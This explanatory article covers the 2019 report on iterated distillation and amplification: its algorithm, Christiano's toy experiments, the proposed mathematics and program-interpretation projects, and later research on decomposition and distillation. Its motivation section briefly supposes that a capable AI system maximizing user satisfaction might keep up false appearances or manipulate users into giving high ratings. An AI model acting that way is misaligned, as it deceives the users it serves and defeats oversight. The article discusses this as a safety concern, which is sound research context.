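# "Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification" by Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller

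## The report and the training method it explains

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* is a technical document of about 20 pages by Owain Evans, William Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller, dated 3 July 2019. It introduces iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training method from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and then proposes three machine learning projects. In IDA, a model solves harder tasks by splitting them into tasks it can already do, then trains to give the resulting answers directly, and the cycle repeats. Project 1 would have a model solve high-school mathematics problems by breaking them into easier problems. Project 2 would apply IDA to neural program interpretation, where a neural network trains on the internal steps of a computer program as well as its inputs and outputs. Project 3 would study adaptive computation, the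 practice of spending more computation on the inputs that need it.

The document reports no new experiments. Evans and colleagues wrote that, as of June 2019, they were not working on the projects. They hoped to start a discussion and find collaborators.

### Tasks too hard to demonstrate or to reward

Any machine learning model needs a training signal that indicates what a good answer looks like. In supervised learning, the signal is a set of labelled examples, each a question with its correct answer. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward, a score for how well the model did. A program can sometimes compute the signal, as with the score in a game of Go. When no program can, people often supply it by doing the task themselves or by judging the model's attempts.

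*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task, or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Training on actual outcomes is possible in principle but very slow, since it could mean waiting several years to measure economic growth. The usual alternative is to train on a substitute that is easier to measure, which raises a safety concern. For instance, users' reported satisfaction tends to go along with long-term benefit to society, but a capable system that maximizes it might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

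IDA is meant for tasks of this kind that people partly understand. Evans and colleagues assume that people know roughly how to approach the task and can demonstrate or reward the easy cases, but cannot provide as many demonstrations or rewards for the hard cases as ordinary training needs. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. Nobody can do the whole job at once, but a person can break it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. A person can also do a very small piece, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. IDA tries to build a training signal for the whole job from those two abilities.

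### The algorithm

The formal account starts with a set of tasks T, sorted into classes T₀, T₁, …, T_N, each harder for people than the one before. The training data contain correct solutions for the easiest class, T₀, and human demonstrations of decomposition, in which someone splits a task from Tₙ into finitely many tasks from Tₙ₋₁ and then combines the answers. The data contain no solutions for tasks above T₀.

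A model M, typically a neural network, then goes through the following steps.

1. **Base case.** M learns by supervised learning to reproduce the known answers to the tasks in T₀.
2. **Recursive step.** M learns, again by supervised learning, to imitate the human demonstrations: how to split a task, and how to put the partial answers together.
3. **Amplification.** M takes tasks from Tₙ, beginning with n = 1, splits each into tasks from Tₙ₋₁, answers those directly, and combines the results.
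4. **Distillation.** M trains on the answers from step 3 until it can solve tasks in Tₙ directly, in a single call and without splitting anything.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat with n increased by one. Amplification makes M more capable but slower, because answering one question now takes many calls to M. Distillation is meant to restore the speed. The name "distillation" comes from an older technique in which a small network learns to copy the behaviour of a large one. Here, a network learns to copy a slower process made of many calls to itself.

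Evans and colleagues treat answering, splitting and combining as turning one string of symbols into another, so one network can do all three, though separate networks would also work. Using a single network simplifies the explanation, as does presenting the steps in a strict order. In practice, M would keep learning to split harder tasks, and people would keep adding solved easy cases, while the cycle of amplification and distillation was running.

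If supervised learning worked perfectly in every round, M would eventually be able to solve any task in T with one call. Evans and colleagues do not expect this, and suggest using reinforcement learning for the distillation, or letting M fall back on the slow process where the fast one is unreliable (the subject of Project 3). Errors matter more here than in ordinary supervised learning, because above T₀ the training answers come from M itself. If M gets a tenth of the T₁ tasks wrong, those wrong answers are used to construct the targets for T₂.

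The other condition is that people must be able to decompose every task in Tₙ into tasks in Tₙ₋₁. Better training can't meet this condition, which Evans and colleagues call a strong assumption. A task that can't be decomposed this way can't be reduced to the base case, so IDA produces no trustworthy label for it or for any harder task whose decomposition includes it. Whether interesting tasks can be decomposed this way is an empirical question, which Stuhlmüller's non-profit, Ought, was by then studying in experiments with people.

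### The multiplication tree

Evans and colleagues use the multiplication of large integers to illustrate the method, though they had not implemented this example. They assume that M can already add. The base case consists of products of single digits, such as 5 × 6, and multiplications by 10, such as 10 × 234. The demonstrations of decomposition use ordinary rules of algebra, for instance 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7.

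Given 384 × 19, M can first split the larger number:

384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19

and then split each half again:

384 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9 + 80 × 19 + 4 × 19 = 3,000 + 2,700 + 1,520 + 76 = 7,296

Only one of the four products in the last line, 300 × 10, is a base case. The others need further splitting (for example, 4 × 19 into 4 × 10 and 4 × 9) until only single digits and tens remain. The splits form a tree with 384 × 19 at the root.

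Without distillation, M could answer any multiplication exactly by working through the whole tree, but the tree can be very large. If every task splits into two and the question lies ten levels above the base case, the bottom row has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tasks. At twenty levels it has more than a million. The work in long multiplication grows more slowly, since two n-digit numbers need only n² single-digit products, but Evans and colleagues are concerned with recursive decomposition in general, where the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

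IDA is meant to avoid building that tree. By the time M reaches the tenth class of tasks, it has already learned to answer those in the ninth in one call each. Amplification then takes one split, two direct answers and a step to combine them, however many levels remain above the base case. Each round of distillation trains the network to handle one more level of the tree directly, and at the end M should return the answer to 384 × 19, or 79,332 × 2,927, in one call.

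Evans and colleagues say that a small standard network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even from correct answers, and that no model can in general compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one. But they think a good approximation may be enough, and they cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a tree search that calls the network many times finds better ones, and the network then trains to predict what the search found. The result falls short of perfect play but is very strong, especially when the search also runs during matches. AlphaZero's search relies on a fixed simulator of the game and a definition of winning. IDA instead uses a learned model of human reasoning steps and has no external score, so what counts as a good answer is implicit in how people split questions and combine the answers.

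### The one implementation in 2019

When Evans and colleagues wrote, the only published implementation of IDA was by Christiano and colleagues (2018), who tested it on five toy problems from computer science. In each, the model receives a body of data, such as a graph or a list of definitions, and answers questions about it. The table describes the full-size problems in slightly simplified form and gives the number of times the experimenters had to consult the source of correct decompositions.

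| Problem | Question | How it splits | Decomposition queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the rounds, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable among 64, where most are defined from earlier ones? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
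| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group of points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lie between x and y in a graph with 64 points? | Find the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all six-digit binary strings matching a pattern add up to? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

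Wildcard search is the clearest example of the exponential growth. Each extra blank in the pattern doubles the number of matching strings, so checking every match for a pattern with six blanks takes 64 look-ups.

Christiano and colleagues used a hard-coded algorithm instead of a human to decompose questions. To consult the algorithm less often, they trained one network to imitate it while another learned to answer questions. The imitating network generated a series of sub-questions, the answering network answered them, and the imitating network combined the answers into a result on which the answering network trained. For elementary facts, such as whether an edge joins two points, the imitating network received the true answer immediately, which brought correct information about the data into the training loop.

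At the outset the answering network replied at random, and most of what it returned was useless. Some questions, though, need no help beyond the elementary facts, and the network learned to copy the answers to those. With these in hand the imitator could deal with slightly harder questions, and so on outward. The problems started at size 8 and grew towards 64, moving up a notch whenever the network matched at least 85% of its training targets. (Supervised learning needed a schedule of growing problems too, so IDA gained no advantage from it.)

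Christiano and colleagues also trained a supervised baseline directly on correct answers. The IDA-trained model came close to the baseline's accuracy on all five problems, with a modest increase in the number of training steps. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took between three and ten calls to both networks. However, it needed far less outside input, using 6,000 to 24,000 decomposition queries, while the baseline used tens of millions of labelled answers, at least several hundred times as many.

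The result most relevant to IDA is that the training loop remained stable. The network's training targets changed as it improved, and it had no correct answers to its main questions to learn from, so it might well have settled on nonsense. Errors built up a little with depth but stayed small enough for the method to work. In the permutation problem, a distilled answer was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified one it imitated, and an amplified answer somewhat less accurate than the simpler answers used to produce it, because several of those have to be right at once.

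The saving in data is harder to carry over to other problems because the decompositions came from a program that split every question correctly and in the same way. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. They also said that the experiments provided no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce.

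### What Evans and colleagues wanted to add

All three proposed projects build on the 2018 experiments, in which Christiano and colleagues trained a new model for each type of problem. Each model only split problems into smaller ones of much the same kind, such as a shortest-path problem into problems about shorter paths. Evans and colleagues wanted a single model that could perform many kinds of decomposition. For instance, finding the derivative of a function at a point may require three different skills: expanding an expression, differentiating it, and then substituting a number.

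They also wanted to test generalization, meaning performance on problems unlike those in the training data, such as problems with larger numbers or longer inputs. They chose mathematics and neural programming partly because earlier research in those fields already included such tests.

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used decomposition only to generate training data, and the finished network might solve a problem in a quite different way. Evans and colleagues proposed using decomposition at test time as well, so that a model facing a hard question could split it and make several calls, much as AlphaZero searches during a match. An IDA-trained model that uses amplification only in training does well if it matches the supervised baseline on fewer labels, but one that also uses it at test time might beat the baseline.

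The ultimate goal of IDA is to solve problems that no other approach can solve. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller wrote that their projects were not primarily aimed at that goal, though they might be a useful first step. To help align advanced systems, IDA would probably have to handle sophisticated reasoning in natural language, and in mid-2019 they knew of no published research on IDA that attempted natural language tasks.

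### Authors, funding and institutions

The title page lists Evans at the University of Oxford, Saunders at the University of Toronto, and Stuhlmüller at Ought, the San Francisco organisation he had founded and led. The authors were more closely connected than these affiliations suggest. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Evans was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre concerned with large-scale risks, from 2015, and was also a research scientist at Ought from 2019. Ought reported in December 2018 that Saunders, then a Toronto student, had visited its office in September and would return in January, and that they had begun a project on using machine learning for amplification. In the same update, Ought said it was not actively working on machine learning projects itself but would gladly collaborate with academics, which is also the position of the 2019 document.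 According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), Saunders joined as a research intern in May 2019, two months before the date on the title page, and by October he was leading its machine learning work.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on risks from AI, paid for the work through a grant numbered RFP2-178 in the acknowledgements. This is almost certainly its $225,000 award for research on factored cognition, which means solving a complex thinking task through small, self-contained pieces of work by people or models who do not see the whole. The institute's page on that award, *Factored Cognition* (2023), gives no grant number, but it lists Evans as primary investigator and has an abstract about IDA. The "RFP2" also fits, since the award came from the *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, the institute's second programme on AI safety. The only other grant from the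 institute on Evans's CV ran from 2015 to 2018 and was for a project on inferring human values.

It is less clear who issued the document. Evans calls it an "FHI Technical Report" on his home page, but only a "Technical report" in his 2020 CV. It is missing from the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, which the institute describes as a complete archive of its technical reports and which includes an earlier one by Evans and Stuhlmüller, number 2018-2. FHI probably never issued the 2019 document in its numbered series.

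Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In September 2023, Ought spun off its research assistant, Elicit, as a separate company, sold it the intellectual property, transferred most of its staff to it and kept an equity stake (Ought, 2023). The spin-off was still the latest entry in Ought's *Updates* in January 2026. By autumn 2025, Evans was directing Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and was still on Ought's board, while Saunders was at Anthropic and Stuhlmüller at Elicit.

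## Learning to decompose problems: the mathematics project

In Project 1, Evans and colleagues proposed using IDA to train a single model on high-school mathematics. The model itself would learn to decompose problems, and would answer each sub-problem in a separate call. Their example defines two functions, g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, and asks for the derivative of f at x = 1. It splits into three sub-problems:

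1. Write f as a polynomial. Putting x − 2 in place of g(x) gives x(x − 2) + 3x³, so f(x) = 3x³ + x² − 2x.
2. Differentiate 3x³ + x² − 2x. The answer is f′(x) = 9x² + 2x − 2.
3. Find the value of 9x² + 2x − 2 at x = 1. The answer is 9 + 2 − 2 = 9.

The call that differentiates is not given g, and the last call needs no calculus. The model could also split the first sub-problem further, into substituting g and expanding the brackets.

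A language model can write the same three lines in a single pass, which researchers call chain of thought. Each step can then draw on the whole problem and all the earlier lines, so no line has to make sense alone. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) classes this as implicit decomposition, because the steps follow the structure of the problem but the model never states any sub-problems. IDA needs explicit sub-problems, because a self-contained question such as "differentiate 3x³ + x² − 2x" can serve as a training example in the next round, and the model can apply what it learns to other problems.

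Learned decomposition also differs from search over formal proofs. When a problem is in a formal language, a program can list the legal next steps and try them by brute force, as a chess program does with moves. Evans and colleagues encouraged IDA research on formal problems but chose problems in ordinary language for Project 1. There is often no obvious way to decompose these, which makes them more like problems in science, philosophy or everyday reasoning.

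### The dataset and the proposed experiments

The problems would come from the dataset in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019). A program generates the questions, which cover arithmetic, algebra, calculus, probability and number theory, with two million training examples of each type. For most types, it picks the answer first and works backwards to a question. It can also chain types, so that the answer to one question becomes an input to the next. A model's answer counts as correct only if it matches the dataset's answer character for character.

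One set of test questions stays within the ranges used in training, and another, for extrapolation, has larger numbers, more numbers or more steps. The best model in 2019 was a Transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models, with 30 million parameters. It scored 76% within the training ranges and 50% on extrapolation. The model was tiny by current standards, so those scores are now only of historical interest, but its mistakes show why decomposition looked promising. It scored 90% or more on adding and subtracting several numbers, and on multiplying and dividing them, but only about 50% when a question mixed all four operations with brackets. Mixed questions have no shortcut, because the model must work out intermediate values and then use them. When asked to add up a row of ones, it was right for up to six ones but answered 6 for seven. Saxton and colleagues took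 such results as evidence that the model had learned shallow tricks for many question types instead of calculating step by step.

To train a model to decompose these questions, Evans and colleagues needed examples of good decompositions. People could write them, an approach that would also work outside mathematics. But Evans and colleagues doubted that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions, so researchers would have to find out which ones help and teach experts to write them.

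Evans and colleagues suggested starting instead with a program that decomposes questions by running the question generator in reverse. One question in the dataset is "Let j = -5 - 28. Is j/6*(-14) a composite number?" The generator built it by joining a calculation to a question about factors. The program would reverse this by computing j = −33, then −33/6 × (−14) = 77, and then checking that 77 = 7 × 11 is composite. Evans and colleagues were unsure whether these decompositions would be too fine or too coarse for IDA. A network trained on the decompositions of an efficient program is also unlikely to outperform that program, so the experiment would serve to study IDA rather than to improve on existing methods for solving mathematics problems.

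They proposed three baselines:

- **Supervised learning.** The model trains on questions and answers alone, as in the original experiments.
- **Decomposition as an auxiliary target.** The model trains on the same decompositions as the IDA model, but writes the decomposition and the answer together, without separate calls. If it did as well as the IDA model, the benefit would come from seeing the steps, and the separate calls would add nothing.
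- **Symbolic mathematics.** The model translates the question into input for a program such as SymPy, which does exact algebra.

*Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) later tested the symbolic approach by pairing a Transformer with a symbolic library. The combination scored 87.9% within the training ranges and 73.4% on extrapolation, compared with 76.4% and 50.5% for a Transformer alone. An IDA model would therefore have to beat the Transformer alone by about 23 points on extrapolation just to match this fairly simple use of existing software.

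Evans and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether amplification at test time would beat both the supervised baseline and a single call to the distilled model, particularly on extrapolation. They also asked whether IDA with few labelled answers could rival supervised learning with many, and how robust the amplified model would be to noisy training data and to the network's own errors. The network's errors matter even in small problems. If the model gets each of the three sub-problems in the derivative example right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only about 73% of the time.

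### Decomposition with GPT-2 at Ought

The work closest to Project 1 at the time came from Ought, where Saunders led experiments with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The experiments used questions about facts and estimates instead of school mathematics, and Ought did not describe them as an implementation of Project 1.

The first experiment used Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that take several look-ups, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. Ought's system used GPT-2 to split a question into sub-questions, sent those to Google, and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought gave no score for GPT-2 without decomposition, so the result doesn't show how much the splitting helped.

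For the second experiment, Ought wrote its own estimation questions, such as how many cells an adult frog of a certain tiny species has. A good decomposition is to find the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then divide the first by the second. On held-out questions, GPT-2's steps matched the steps people wrote 15% of the time. This probably understates its ability, since a question can have several sensible decompositions.

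GPT-2 learned from the human demonstrations only when they had a rigid format: a formal restatement of the question, then numbered quantities to find, then a formula combining them. The team also found that its models' error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, so each halving of the error took the same multiple of the data, though that multiple depended on the task. The team could therefore compare formats on small samples before collecting a large dataset, which helped it settle on the rigid one. Ought considered the results weak initial evidence that fine-tuning general language models on decomposition might be promising.

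### Decomposition against direct answering

Language models can now decompose many problems without special training, but decomposing them often doesn't help. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports 93.2% accuracy for chain of thought, using an average of 396 tokens (word fragments) per question. Planning sub-tasks and carrying them out in separate calls gave 92.3% accuracy and used 2,443 tokens, about six times as many.

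A fair test of decomposition has to give the direct method as much computation as the decomposed one. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The system splits a problem repeatedly until the pieces look easy, and gives the model each piece without the history of the larger problem. The baselines use similar computation to sample many chains of thought and choose the most consistent answer. The tasks are simple but long, such as joining one letter from each word in a list.

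Decomposition hurt performance on short lists but improved it on long ones. With worked examples of the same task, it began to help somewhere between 20 and 50 words, and with only general examples, between 10 and 20. On a harder task, replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, it began to help between five and seven words. This is the extrapolation benefit that Evans and colleagues hoped for, though only on toy tasks and with a model that had not been trained to decompose problems.

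*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found no such benefit on questions that combine several facts about the world. Tran and Kiela gave four models the same budget of reasoning tokens, either for one continuous chain or divided among a planner's sub-tasks. At 500 tokens, a single chain averaged 39.0%, sub-tasks in sequence 37.6%, and sub-tasks in parallel 34.2%. Decomposition did better at 100 tokens, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning under either method. At every larger budget, a single chain was best or statistically tied for best.

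Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model can see, and M the messages that pass between the separate calls. Since the system produces M from C, M can't carry more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal reader of C therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models often miss relevant details in long contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect decomposition to become competitive when this happens. The theorem also doesn't account for how hard the computation is. In the multiplication example, the digits determine the product, but a small network can't compute it in one call.

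*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) also predicts a threshold. It treats a task as a choice among many answers and shows that error grows as a power of the number of options, so several small choices can produce less error than one large one. Below a critical number of options per step, extra steps increase the error. Above it, there is a best number of steps, and adding more can't reduce the error further.

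In all these systems, the model decomposed problems without being specifically trained to do so. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to decompose competition mathematics problems. A model first writes at least three sub-problems, then receives them with the original problem and works towards an answer. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct final answers and the sets of sub-problems that lead to them. The table gives average accuracy on four competition benchmarks, with one attempt per problem.

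| Model | Chain of thought | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 37.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, after longer training on hard problems | 49.9% | 51.3% |

Decomposition did worse than chain of thought before training and better afterwards. Its 8.6-point lead with Qwen3-4B is partly misleading, because training on chain of thought made that model worse than it was at the start. In the longer training run, where both methods had 32 attempts at each training problem, decomposition led by 1.4 points. The lead was 4.7 points when a test problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

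It is also unclear how much the trained model relied on its sub-problems. It answered them one by one in only 43% of cases, and when Liang and colleagues rewarded it for doing so consistently, its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. The sub-problems may have worked partly as hints, which the model could follow or ignore because it still had access to the original problem. In IDA, by contrast, the answers to the sub-problems have to be good enough to build the final answer from.

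### Learning from easier problems

The other hope for Project 1 was to learn to solve hard problems from few labelled answers. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) came close to this for integration. A model writes easier variants of a hard integral, then easier variants of those, and trains on the whole collection by reinforcement learning. This requires no labelled answers, because a program checks each proposed answer against a numerical estimate of the integral around five random points.

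Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, went from 1% to 82% on 100 undergraduate problems after training on ten integrals and about 500 easier variants of each. Training on the ten originals alone never got above 3% and soon fell to zero, so the variants were essential. A stronger model with 7 billion parameters went from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. It reached 90% when it also trained on variants of each exam question it had failed. Simonds and Yoshiyama scored this last result generously, counting a question as solved if any answer during the extra training passed the check.

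LADDER and IDA both use easy problems to reach hard ones, but LADDER's easy problems are variants of the original problem rather than parts of it. One example starts with the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) and moves to x²/(x⁴ + 1), then 1/(x² + 1), then 1/x². LADDER doesn't combine the answers to these variants into an answer to the first integral. The order of difficulty is also wrong, because the first expression simplifies to the third, and the second is harder than either. LADDER tolerates badly chosen variants because its reward comes from a numerical check that doesn't depend on them. IDA lacks this protection, since a bad decomposition can produce a wrong training answer.

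### Fermat's Last Theorem as divided work

By late 2026, AI systems could do mathematics far beyond anything in Project 1, including original work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Dozens of Claude agents divided up the work of writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and finished it in 11 days. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the proof in September. It contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

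The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the unit of work as a "card", with one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. It was also hard to judge how much work a card would take. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another then noticed that its proof depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months.

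The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so they did not have to invent the overall decomposition. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician leading a human effort to formalize the theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result. It does show that a large team of models can divide a very large task into precise pieces and put the results together.

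Lean made this much easier than the tasks IDA is for. It rejects a faulty proof of any card, so a mistake can't pass unnoticed into the theorems that depend on it. It also exposes bad splits, because a false sub-theorem can't be proved, and true sub-theorems that don't imply the main theorem can't complete its proof. A developer can also use the checker to reward a model for correct proofs, without asking people how to split anything. By contrast, a bad decomposition of a question about economic policy can produce a plausible but wrong report, with nothing to reveal the error. LADDER and the experiments by Liang and colleagues also relied on a checker or on known answers. They provide evidence about solving problems through easier ones, but not about whether people can trust answers they can't check independently.

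### When the parts are harder than the whole

Project 1 also assumes that a model can learn the sub-problems about as easily as the problem itself. A commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 forum post about Christiano's approach, offered a counterexample. A neural network can learn from measurements to predict some property of a molecule, without any physics. If the person demonstrating decompositions knows quantum mechanics, one sub-task will be to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder for a network to learn than the property. If the person doesn't know quantum mechanics, the sub-tasks will include inventing it.

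The best reply in the discussion was that the model doesn't have to do quantum mechanics. A full tree of sub-tasks would solve the problem easily, but with distillation between the levels, many branches would get stuck on steps the network can't learn. IDA should then look for whatever structure does allow a prediction, even an opaque rule that happens to work. The participant suggested the more direct route of training separate models on the measurements and letting the person use them as tools in the next round. The respondent accepted that IDA might end up doing this, though it might have more natural ways to bring in such models.

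This answers the molecule example fairly well, partly because measurements exist and ordinary supervised learning can use them. But it weakens the case for IDA as a safety method. For people to oversee the network properly, the amplified process should be able to reproduce or check most of the network's implicit reasoning. It can't do that for an opaque rule, so people would need a separate argument that the rule is safe. For molecules, they could test the rule's predictions against measurements, but for the tasks IDA is meant for, such measurements are scarce or very slow to get.

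## Distilling slow answers into a fast model, and when to fall back

Distillation can fail because the network is too small to learn the task in one call, or because the tree of calls is too large to compress, as Evans and colleagues warned in their multiplication example.

Small errors also add up quickly. If an answer needs 50 sub-answers, each independently right 99% of the time, all 50 are right only about 60% of the time. Getting all 50 right 95% of the time would require about 99.9% accuracy on each.

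Distillation reduces the number of calls, but a network that copies its training answers also copies their mistakes. Suppose every task splits in two, the model gets 99.9% of base cases right, and it makes no new mistakes when splitting, combining or distilling. An answer ten levels up depends on 1,024 base cases, and if errors are independent, all of them are right only about 36% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, and some don't change the final answer, so that answer could be right much more often.

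### Learning from the steps of programs

Project 2 took its decompositions from computer programs. A program splits its task into procedures, which call other procedures, down to the basic operations of the programming language. An execution trace records everything the program does on one input. In neural program interpretation (NPI), a network trains on these traces, including which procedure calls which. An early system by Reed and de Freitas used one network to run programs for addition, sorting and rotating three-dimensional models. As in IDA, the hope is that a network trained on the steps will perform better on unfamiliar inputs than one trained only on questions and answers.

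Evans and colleagues proposed two directions. The first was to distil programs, so that a single call replaces an elaborate computation, perhaps keeping the exact program as a slower alternative. Most NPI research had not attempted this, because its networks carried out every step. The second direction was to reproduce existing NPI results in a more general framework that could also learn from human decompositions in natural language. NPI systems usually relied on an environment built for the task, such as a scratchpad with movable pointers for addition.

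Using arithmetic and sorting programs would allow comparison with earlier work, but Evans and colleagues doubted how much the lessons would carry over, and suggested also trying programs that query databases or handle text and images. They favoured purely functional programs, in which a procedure's result depends only on its inputs, much like a self-contained sub-question in IDA. They also wanted the network to learn basic operations from examples instead of having them built in, because researchers may not know in advance what the basic operations are when humans do the decomposing.

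The right objective was also an open question. Some NPI research aimed for perfect performance on a narrow task, but IDA might benefit more from a single network that learns many algorithms and is usually right on much larger inputs.

Evans and colleagues summarise an especially encouraging 2017 result by Cai and colleagues, who let a procedure call itself and cleared the network's internal memory at each call. This turned a problem of any size into a series of short calls, each much like those in training. The system generalised perfectly on every task they tried, though the tasks were simple. By comparison, Neural Program Lattices, another system of the period, could add 500-digit numbers but not 1,000-digit ones. The recursion result supports decomposition more than distillation, because the network still worked through every step.

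In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) has since introduced Code World Model, a large language model with 32 billion parameters trained partly on execution traces, which are records of running Python programs. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains that such models predict, at each step, which statement runs next and what values the variables then have. If x is 3 and the next line is y = x + 1, the model should predict that y becomes 4. This is close to NPI on a much larger scale, but the model writes out the intermediate states instead of distilling the program into one call.

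### Multiplication without written steps

Multiplication is a good test of whether a network can absorb a whole program. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 before giving 408. They then deleted the written steps a few symbols at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training the model until it gave the answer directly.

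The resulting model multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time and was about 11 times as fast as a model that wrote out its working. When Deng and colleagues trained the same network on questions and answers alone, it scored 0% on nine-digit numbers and only 29% on four-digit ones. With 11-digit numbers, their method could train the model to do only some of the steps without writing them out. With the rest still written out, the model was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as with full working.

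The gains were smaller on GSM8K's school word problems. After this training, Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 51% without writing out steps. It scored 38% after training on answers alone and 68% when it wrote out the steps.

The multiplication result partly addresses the warning about small networks, although Evans and colleagues had a simpler kind of network in mind than GPT-2. Producing the answer is also a single call only in a loose sense, because a language model runs once for each token and can use the digits it has already written.

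Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a much smaller model to see why gradual removal works. A two-layer network trained this way multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed under 1%, even with 12 layers. The networks with ordinary training learned the digits at either end of the answer but not those in the middle, which depend on many pairs of digits.

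For example, write the two numbers as a₃a₂a₁a₀ and b₃b₂b₁b₀. The hundreds digit of the product depends on

a₂b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₀b₂ + carry

and the carry depends on further products. In the successful network, the first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then fetched the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. Gradual removal had thus produced a small tree of sub-tasks inside the network.

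Bai and colleagues then trained a two-layer network without written steps, but also trained it to predict the running sum that each digit comes from. It reached 99% accuracy. The network was therefore large enough to solve the task, but ordinary training didn't lead it to the solution.

The basic IDA algorithm distils from pairs of questions and final answers, the same kind of training that failed here. Amplification also produces intermediate answers. Researchers could use these as extra training targets, or have the model write them out at first and gradually remove them.

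*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line. Once the digit products are in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is further evidence that network size wasn't the obstacle, although the network multiplies by repeating a local step many times rather than compressing the computation.

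Questions that chain two facts have been harder to distil. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four language models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 such pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For another 243, the models saw only the separate facts. They recalled those facts and could combine them in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Training the two facts into different layers, in the order the network would need them, didn't help.

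The models can do such reasoning in some cases. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the combined questions without written steps when one fact was invented and the other was something it could already recall, such as who created a programming language. Models also had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network learns to output "Hay" in a form it can't use as input to the next look-up.

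The failure on the 243 held-out pairs is a concern for IDA. A network can answer every sub-question correctly and train on hundreds of combined answers, yet still not learn to produce new combinations in a single call. Researchers would need to test distillation on combinations left out of training, and keep the slow process where distillation fails.

### Training on a model's own answers

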